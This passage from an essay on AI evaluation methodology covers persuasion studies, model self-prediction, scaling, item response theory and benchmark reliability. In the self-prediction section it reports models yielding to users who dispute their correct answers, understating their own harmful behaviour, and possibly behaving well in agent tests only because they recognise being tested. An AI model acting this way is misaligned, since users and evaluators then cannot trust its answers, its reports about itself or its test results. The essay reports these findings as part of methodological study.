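A ceiling on opinion change is less plausible. The newer GPT-4o would not have beaten the older one by 3.5 points if both had already reached the maximum. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer or similar models with people in 18,978 conversations. In the first two of the project's four experiments, the models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points, compared with 8.3 for elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The same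 debaters reached 9.7 after coaching with the AI that had beaten them. Human skill is therefore not an upper limit, although no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers in the 2024 study of single messages.

The 2025 and 2026 studies used different issues and control groups, and the 2026 average of 13.9 points includes a version of GPT-4o. The difference between that average and the 11.8 points for the newer GPT-4o in the 2025 study therefore doesn't establish an improvement.

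The amount of text made a large difference. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the effect fell by 4.2 points and the models did no better than the coached debaters. A test with short, slow replies would have missed most of the models' advantage.

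Across 13 groups of persuaders, human and AI, the number of factual claims per conversation explained 89 percent of the variance in average persuasiveness. The groups varied widely, from about 3 claims for the uncoached debaters to 37 for the unrestricted models, and averaging by group removes most of the differences between individual conversations. The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the restricted models with fewer than half as many claims.

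Persuasion has a local ceiling among people who already agree, because they have less room to move. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. A study with many participants who already agree could find little difference between a good persuader and an excellent one.

None of this shows whether size still matters among the strongest models. Their developers do not publish parameter counts, and six models would be too few for a useful correlation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models (p = 0.596), but it had only three to five results per group, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Its authors urge caution.

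### The same prompt with newer models

The information prompt did not make every newer model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same prompt as the 2025 study in two experiments with 19,145 participants and found no overall gain over a plain instruction to persuade. The second experiment, in November 2025, produced these effects, measured as the change in the percentage of people who took the model's side.

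| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt, so a study that used only one of them would have reached a very different conclusion about GPT-5 depending on which it chose. The standard errors are between 2 and 5 points, so the exact order is uncertain, but GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7, with standard errors of about 1.

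Chen and colleagues suggest that the prompt works differently on different models. Conversation length may also have contributed. Their chatbots typically wrote about 600 to 750 words per conversation, compared with roughly 1,900 for the unrestricted models in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and an instruction to supply facts may help less when a chatbot writes less. Chen and colleagues also found that a chatbot's use of sources and numbers was almost unrelated to opinion change, although they rated this use on a scale from 1 to 5 instead of counting claims.

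Another earlier finding, from a study that Chen, Kalla and Le took part in, was that there was no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and real campaign advertisements. This time, the models raised support for an immigration policy by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers used the advertisement's effect from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the participants. The models raised support by 13.6 points, compared with an adjusted effect of 5.9 for the advertisement.

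They conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. The results fit that explanation but don't separate the effect of capability from other changes, because developers changed size, training and style together. General capability also didn't predict the newer models' persuasiveness ranking well. xAI had reported that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, but Grok 4 was the least persuasive of the four models in November.

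### When there is nothing to correlate

A correlation can be calculated only if both quantities vary. This caused difficulties in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which tested whether models can predict their own behavior. In one of its nine evaluations, a model answers questions on many subjects and a user then disputes its correct answers. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model gave in on each subject, asked it to predict those rates, and correlated its predictions with the measured rates.

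Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject, so its predictions had a standard deviation of zero and the correlation was undefined. Blandfort and Pawar count such correlations as zero, because a constant prediction cannot show which subjects are riskier. The correlation for these simple self-reports averaged 0.04 over all models and evaluations. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. But asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked just as well, at 0.28, so the models' answers seem to reflect general knowledge about AI systems.

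Several of the most advanced models almost never misbehaved in the agent tests, where a model acts through tools over many steps, so their behavior hardly varied. Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases in which the behavior was nearly constant or too noisy to rank. This is reasonable when studying correlations, but it can remove accurate predictions. If a model correctly predicts that it will never misuse a tool, its error is zero but its correlation is undefined. A model that predicts rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent when the true rates are 60, 70 and 80 percent has a correlation of 1, although every prediction is 50 percentage points too low. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also report the average size and direction of the errors, and found that models understate their harmful behavior.

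The exclusions also limited the comparison between smaller and more advanced models to four of the nine evaluations. The correlation between self-reports and behavior was only 0.02 higher for the advanced models, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Blandfort and Pawar rightly call this a null result and do not claim that the two groups are equal. The models may also have behaved well in the agent tests because they recognized that they were being tested. If so, the constant behavior would not carry over to real use.

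### From one model to 41

A study of a single model cannot show whether size matters. In 2023, Sean Trott and others tested text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, on false-belief stories. In a typical story, John puts a book in a box and someone else moves it to a basket. A reader who keeps track of John's beliefs expects him to look in the box if he was away during the move, and in the basket if he watched it.

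OpenAI has since withdrawn that model. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the original 192 passages to 41 open-weight models from five families. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two locations as the final word.

The main finding held up. Of the 41 models, 14 responded to what the character knew to a statistically significant degree, but no model matched the original human participants, who were right 82.7 percent of the time. The best models reached 74.5 percent, roughly the level of GPT-3, and the average was 56.4 percent. Some of the other 27 models may have had an effect too small to detect, but someone who tested only one of them in 2023 would probably have reported that language models fail the test.

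The wider range also made it possible to study size. Accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Size, amount of training text and instruction tuning together explained 44 percent of the variance in accuracy, but only size was a significant predictor. The relationship was loose, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters beat the version with 32 billion. The scoring may explain part of this looseness, because it compares two possible endings, and that step weakened correlations in Schaeffer and colleagues' data.

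Many of the 41 models are different sizes or versions of the same model, so they are not 41 independent cases. They were also fairly small by current standards, and in the main test they completed a sentence without reasoning first. The gap between 74.5 and 82.7 percent therefore describes these models under this test, not a limit on what current systems can do with such stories.

### Published studies of outdated models

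Readers often see results for models that have long been surpassed. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, searched the research literature from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 papers evaluating language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the tested models with the strongest model publicly available at the time of testing. The index combines many benchmarks into one score per model and sets GPT-5 at 150.

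The median paper was 10.45 points behind, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The papers' gap grew by about 4 points a year. Researchers have not necessarily become slower, because a constant delay between a model's release and its testing would also produce a growing gap if the strongest models improved faster and faster.

The size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to estimate when the models were tested. Only 18.4 percent of the papers available in full stated a date. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and an index value, the median gap was only 3.52 points. This may be because researchers who report dates tend to use newer models, or because the estimated dates are too late for many of the other papers. The typical gap is positive either way, but it could be much smaller than 10 points.

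Weak or unreported elicitation adds to the problem. Only 21.2 percent of full papers on reasoning models report whether reasoning was on or off. About half of all abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical clinical study that tests GPT-4o-mini with a bare prompt and no tools, then reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. Doctors who read only the abstract could reasonably apply that conclusion to the much stronger systems they can use.

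However, Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the evaluations, so they do not know how many conclusions would change. They illustrate how the disadvantages might combine by multiplying nine factors, which leaves about 12 percent of the best available performance. Four of those factors also involve a change of model, and the multiplication assumes that each disadvantage acts independently, so the result is a useful warning but not an estimate of how far published scores fall short.

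They also say METR showed in 2024 that elicitation matters much more than model version on some agent tasks. If they mean METR's March 2024 experiment, the claim is too strong. In that experiment, OpenAI's post-training mattered about as much as a change of model, and METR's own elicitation added much less.

### Why two sound studies can disagree

Newer models can change a result even when the rest of the study stays nearly the same. Claude 3.5 did about as well as campaign advertisements, and later models did better. Both findings can be correct for the models tested. A model's name may not identify the version used, since a replication with GPT-4o could have used either of two versions that differed by 3.5 points. An exact replication with text-davinci-002 is no longer possible.

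Elicitation can also differ, even when both teams believe they used the stronger method. The information prompt raised persuasion in the 2025 study but lowered it for GPT-5. Limiting the length and speed of replies removed the models' advantage over coached debaters. A replication that changes the prompt, the number of turns or the length of replies therefore partly tests those changes.

A replication that covers a narrower range of model sizes can miss a real effect of size. In the 2024 study of single messages, doubling a model's size added about 0.9 points. Suppose a replication compares two models, one twice as large as the other, and measures each model's effect with a standard error of 1 point. The difference between them has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the study will usually fail to detect it. To detect a difference of 0.9 points four times out of five, the study would need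 about twenty times as many participants.

Easier tasks can have the same effect, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent. If a tenfold increase in size raises the success rate from 50 to 73 percent, a 200-question test will almost certainly detect the difference. If the tasks are so easy that the smaller model solves 95.3 percent, the same gain in log-odds adds only 2.9 points, with a standard error of about 1.8, and the effect of size would not be significant in most replications.

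## How can a study separate capability, elicitation and narrow spread?

A study can separate capability, elicitation and narrow spread by running every model at several levels of elicitation, analyzing the results in log-odds, and estimating how much of the variation is due to chance. One score per model is not enough, because strong elicitation and a narrow choice of models can both make scores cluster.

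Suppose four systems have abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and take a test of 200 questions with a difficulty of 1.5. By the success-rate formula used earlier for two systems, they score about 18, 38, 62 and 82 percent without elicitation. If elicitation adds 3 to each system, they score 82, 92, 97 and 99 percent. Neighboring systems are still one unit apart in log-odds, but the standard deviation of their scores falls from 27.8 to 7.7 points. (These figures treat the four as a sample from a larger population.)

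Chance errors also shrink near the ceiling, from about 3.1 to 1.8 points, so the typical correlation between ability and score falls only from 0.99 to 0.92. It would have fallen to 0.87 if the errors had stayed at 3.1 points.

Now suppose the study covers four close competitors instead, with abilities of 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 and 3.

| Abilities | Elicitation | Spread of scores | Chance error | Correlation of ability and score |
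|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 27.8 points | 3.1 points | 0.99 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | +3 | 7.7 points | 1.8 points | 0.92 |
| 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3 | 0 | 4.6 points | 3.0 points | 0.84 |
| 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3 | +3 | 0.4 points | 0.9 points | 0.40 |

The correlation stays high with either strong elicitation or a narrow range alone, but falls to 0.40 with both. Weaker elicitation would raise the correlation, but the scores would reflect capability less closely. It is better to keep the strong elicitation and use harder questions. Raising the difficulty from 1.5 to 4.5 would make the last row the same as the third.

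### Crossing models with elicitation levels

The formula depends on the sum of ability and elicitation, so a single run of each model cannot show how much each contributed. A crossed design, in which every model runs at every level of elicitation, can show how each model responds. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) uses a design of this kind, varying the model and the scaffold independently on the same tasks. A study could proceed in five steps:

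1. Choose models that cover the range of interest, including some close competitors.
2. Define the elicitation levels, such as a bare prompt, a simple scaffold with 1 million tokens, and a tuned scaffold with 10 million.
3. Fix the effort per model in advance, including the working hours and the number of prompts or scaffolds to try.
4. Do all the tuning on tasks that will not count toward the result.
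5. Run every model at every level on the same test tasks, repeat some of the runs, and publish all the results.

The third step keeps researchers from working hardest on the models that interest them most. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper, and less on the others. Whether each model should get the same scaffold or its own best one depends on the study's purpose, but the effort should be equal either way.

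Separate tuning tasks matter even when researchers use a ready-made scaffold. According to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), other researchers found that an official scaffold for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, contains solved examples that overlap with the benchmark's test set. A model could score higher with that scaffold because the examples show it some of the answers.

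A crossed design also needs enough tasks. The same paper ran each combination of three models and four scaffolds on 15 τ-bench tasks. GPT-4o's success rate differed by up to 27 points between scaffolds, but that is only four tasks, a gap that chance could easily produce between the best and worst of four scaffolds.

The tasks should allow every model's score to rise or fall at every level of elicitation. Starace had predicted that writing a plan first would help most on questions with attached documents. On the harder document questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5 already scored 100 percent with the simplest scaffold, so planning could not raise their scores. Haiku 4.5 did very poorly on document questions in general. The results contradicted the prediction but were weak evidence against it. A small pilot on separate tasks could have revealed the problem.

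Publishing all the results lets readers see how each model's score changes as elicitation increases. If two models' scores have both levelled off, the gap between them in log-odds is a reasonable estimate of the difference in capability under those methods. If either score is still rising at the highest level of elicitation, the difference remains uncertain.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates ability from which questions a system answers correctly as well as how many. The success-rate formula is its simplest form. A common extension gives each question its own difficulty *b* and discrimination *a*:

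success rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (ability − *b*)))

Discrimination (*a*) is how sharply a question separates more able systems from less able ones. If *a* is 2, a system one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 88 percent of the time, and a system one unit below succeeds 12 percent. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 percent.

A question's information about a system's ability is *a*² × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the system's success rate on that question. The standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions. For the strongest of the four invented systems, with *a* equal to 1, the standard error is 0.18 without elicitation and 0.68 with it. The systems stay one unit apart on the log-odds scale, but using that scale can't restore the precision lost near the ceiling.

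*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to six safety benchmarks. On one, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 AI models responded safely to more than 95 percent of the prompts, but their estimated abilities still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

Much of that range comes from the log-odds scale. A score of 95.7 percent has log-odds of 3.1 and a score of 99.9 percent has log-odds of 6.9, so the conversion alone puts them almost 4 units apart. On this benchmark of 1,000 prompts, 99.9 percent means one unsafe response, and a second would lower the log-odds by 0.7. The estimated abilities ranked the models almost exactly as the raw scores did, with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. The method shows that models near the ceiling can differ considerably, but it does not reliably show which of two models with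 similar scores is better.

Researchers also use item response theory to shorten tests by keeping the most informative questions. Spagliardi and colleagues chose each model's next prompt based on its earlier responses. On every benchmark where this method reached a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full results, it did so with at least 80 percent fewer prompts.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, had less success with fixed sets of 100 questions chosen by item response theory. They trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation of these models' scores was 0.21 points with the full benchmark and 2.06 with the short version. Among 70 more varied models, the short versions reversed the order of up to 12 percent of pairs, more often for the better models.

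The full HellaSwag has 10,042 questions, and using a hundredth as many would raise the chance error about tenfold if the questions were picked at random. The careful selection therefore did little to make up for the lost questions. This is a good reason not to use a very short test to compare similar models, but item response theory may still help analyze a full set of answers.

Madaan and colleagues' other finding is a problem for both uses. They calculated each question's discrimination, the correlation between success on the question and overall performance, separately for the weaker models and the 14 best. For GSM8K, the two sets of values correlated at −0.30, compared with 0.58 when they divided the models at random. A question that separates weak models may be one that every strong model gets right. Researchers should therefore estimate discrimination using models similar to the ones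 they want to compare.

### A mixed logistic model

Item response theory alone still cannot separate ability from elicitation, but its formula can include both if the study has a crossed design. For each attempt at a task, a mixed logistic model estimates

log-odds of success = baseline + model + elicitation + model × elicitation + task

Suppose the baseline is a weaker model with a simple scaffold, and its log-odds of success on a typical task are 0, or 50 percent. These are the other coefficients:

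- A model coefficient of 1 means that a stronger model's log-odds are 1 higher with the same simple scaffold, which gives 73.1 percent.
- An elicitation coefficient of 0.5 means that a better scaffold raises the weaker model's log-odds by 0.5, to 62.2 percent.
- A model-by-elicitation coefficient, or interaction, of 0.7 means that the better scaffold adds another 0.7 for the stronger model. Its log-odds are then 1 + 0.5 + 0.7 = 2.2, or 90.0 percent.

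With the better scaffold, the gap between the models grows from 23.1 to 27.8 points. If the interaction were zero, the gap would shrink to 19.5 points, even though the scaffold would help both models equally in log-odds. The interaction therefore separates a real difference in benefit from the effect of the percentage scale. The models are 1.7 apart in log-odds with the better scaffold, which is a better estimate of their difference in capability than the model coefficient of 1.

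The task term represents how much easier or harder each task is than a typical one. The statistical model is called mixed because it treats the tasks as a random sample and estimates how much their difficulty varies, but estimates a separate coefficient for each AI model and elicitation level.

Starace's comparison of five models and three scaffolds has eight interaction coefficients, one for each pairing of the four non-baseline models with the two non-baseline scaffolds. Including these coefficients improved the fit significantly, whether or not crashed attempts counted as failures. The scaffolds therefore helped some models more than others.

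Interactions are hard to estimate from few combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) switched five scaffold components on and off in all 32 combinations, using one 8-billion-parameter model. A formula with one coefficient per component explained 87 percent of the variance in combinations left out of the fit. Adding ten interactions between components improved the fit to the combinations used but reduced that figure to 75 percent. A small study may do better to test one interaction specified in advance.

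To study a trait such as size, researchers can replace the model coefficients with the logarithm of the parameter count and add random effects for individual models and model families. The size coefficient is then a slope in log-odds, and the size-by-elicitation coefficient measures how that slope changes with stronger elicitation.

| Finding | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The correlation is lower in a group with a narrower range of sizes, but the slope is the same | Range restriction |
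| The slope in percentage points falls with stronger elicitation, but the slope in log-odds does not | Ceiling effect |
| The slope in log-odds changes with elicitation | Elicitation helps larger and smaller models differently |
| The slope in log-odds is near zero, with a narrow interval | Size makes little difference in these conditions |
| The slope in log-odds is near zero, with a wide interval | The study cannot tell |

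### Checking for a ceiling in real data

A logistic model does not remove every ceiling effect. If 2 percent of the questions are faulty, even a perfect AI system's log-odds can't rise above about 3.9. Researchers therefore need to check whether a result depends on the highest scores.

Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) made such a check in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*. They wrote 100 templates for school mathematics problems in 15 languages, generated 20 versions of each, and tested 46 models, counting a model with reasoning on and off as two. In their mixed logistic regression, the coefficient for model size was 1.77, so a model about 3.6 times as large (one standard deviation on the logarithmic scale) had nearly six times the odds of success.

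Models did better in languages with more text on the web, but this advantage was smaller for larger models (the interaction between model size and amount of text was −0.27). A ceiling on scores could produce the same pattern if large models could still improve in Marathi but not in English. About a quarter of the scores, each for one model in one language, were above 90 percent.

To test this, Enevoldsen and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the 20 models that scored below 90 percent in English. None of these models scored above 90 percent in any language, and their sizes still ranged from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

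They also tried dropping only individual results above 90 percent, but warn that selecting results by their scores biases the estimate. A strong model would lose its English result but keep its Marathi one. Among models with a true success rate near 90 percent, only the unlucky results would remain.

| Data | Size × amount of text | Size |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 models | −0.265 | 1.77 |
| 29 models below 95% in English | −0.205 | 1.84 |
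| 20 models below 90% in English | −0.188 | 1.32 |
| Only individual results up to 90% | −0.245 | 1.78 |

Enevoldsen and colleagues conclude that the ceiling accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the interaction and that the rest is real. They do not conclude this about the size coefficient, which also fell when only 20 models remained. The selection may have caused that fall, because a large model stays in the group only if it is unusually weak in English.

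The same selection makes the remaining interaction less certain. Only one of the 20 models, Apertus-70B, has more than 22 billion parameters. It scored 23 percent in English, although the analysis predicted 75 percent from its size, and averaged 59 percent in the other languages. Because it is so large and did worse in English than in the other languages, it makes size appear to reduce the advantage of English more strongly. The standard deviation of log size hardly changed, from 1.89 to 1.95, so readers could not tell from it how much the upper end of the size range depended on one model. Repeating the analysis without Apertus-70B would show how much the interaction depends on it.

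### Measuring signal against noise

Reliability depends on what a study wants to compare. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, define signal as the variation that matters for a particular claim, and noise as other variation that could change the result. If the claim is about complete systems, a model's good fit with its scaffold is signal. If the claim is about the models themselves, that fit is noise, because it might disappear with another scaffold. For ranking models,

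reliability = *M* / (*M* + *T*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *E*/(*t* × *s*))

*M* is the variance of real differences between models. *T* is the variance from models suiting some tasks better than others, *S* is the same for scaffolds, and *E* is the remaining variance for a single attempt. The study uses *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. The signal-to-noise ratio is *M* divided by the sum of the other three terms, so a ratio of 2.5 means a reliability of 2.5/3.5 = 0.71.

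Suppose *M* and *T* are 1, *S* is 0.5 and *E* is 3.29, the value for a logistic model. With 100 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.78. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.80, because the scaffold term would remain. Using 25 tasks and eight scaffolds would take the same number of runs but give a reliability of 0.89.

Hardy and colleagues estimated these variances for nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Rankings of model and scaffold combinations had a reliability between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of models had a reliability between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.10. For ranking models across many kinds of agent task, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

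The low figures for models are imprecise because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the estimated agreement between scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.58, so the scaffolds might rank models in almost unrelated orders or agree moderately well. Researchers also have to re-estimate reliability whenever the group of models changes, since a narrower group has a smaller *M*.

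Signal-to-noise ratios from different papers may not be comparable. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines signal as how well a benchmark separates better models from worse ones, and noise as random variation between steps in a model's training. Across 30 benchmarks and 375 models, a higher ratio made small experiments a better guide to decisions about larger models. Dropping noisy parts of a benchmark and averaging the results of several saved versions of a model both helped.

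Madaan and colleagues instead divide the average score of their ten nearly identical models by the standard deviation of those scores. The ratio is about 600 for HellaSwag. It is useful for comparing ways of scoring the same benchmark, and they found less noise with probabilities than with right-or-wrong scoring. But the ratio would also be very high for a benchmark on which every model always scored close to 95 percent, even though its scores would not distinguish the models.

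### What a paper should report

A slope may differ between benchmarks or groups of models. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and compared the average effect of model size with how much that effect varied between benchmarks, model architectures, contributors and types of post-training. For ordinary scores, the resulting reliability of the slope was 0.53, so the standard deviation of the slopes was nearly as large as the average slope. For a general factor estimated from all the benchmarks, the reliability was 0.97. Some of that stability is expected, because a general factor captures what the benchmarks have in common.

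A general factor can also be misleading as a measure of capability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors often stand in for model size when the analysis leaves size out, and that methods based on scaling laws ignore measurement error. In Kearns's statistical model, a language model's size influences its capabilities, which influence its scores with some error. This approach predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than the scaling-law method did.

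A paper that compares AI systems, or relates a trait to their results, should report:

- The exact model versions and set-up, including prompts, tools, scaffold, reasoning setting, token budget and number of attempts, and how it counted crashes and unreadable answers.
- The effort spent on each model, including how many prompts or scaffolds the researchers tried, and which tasks they used for tuning.
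- The standard deviation of the trait and of the scores at each elicitation level, and how many scores lie near the floor or ceiling.
- The reliability of the scores within the group compared, and whether it applies to models or to combinations of model and scaffold.
- The slope and its interval, in percentage points and in log-odds, with an allowance for related models.
- How the researchers chose the models, the range of sizes and release dates, the number of separate model families, and whether the result holds without the most extreme model.
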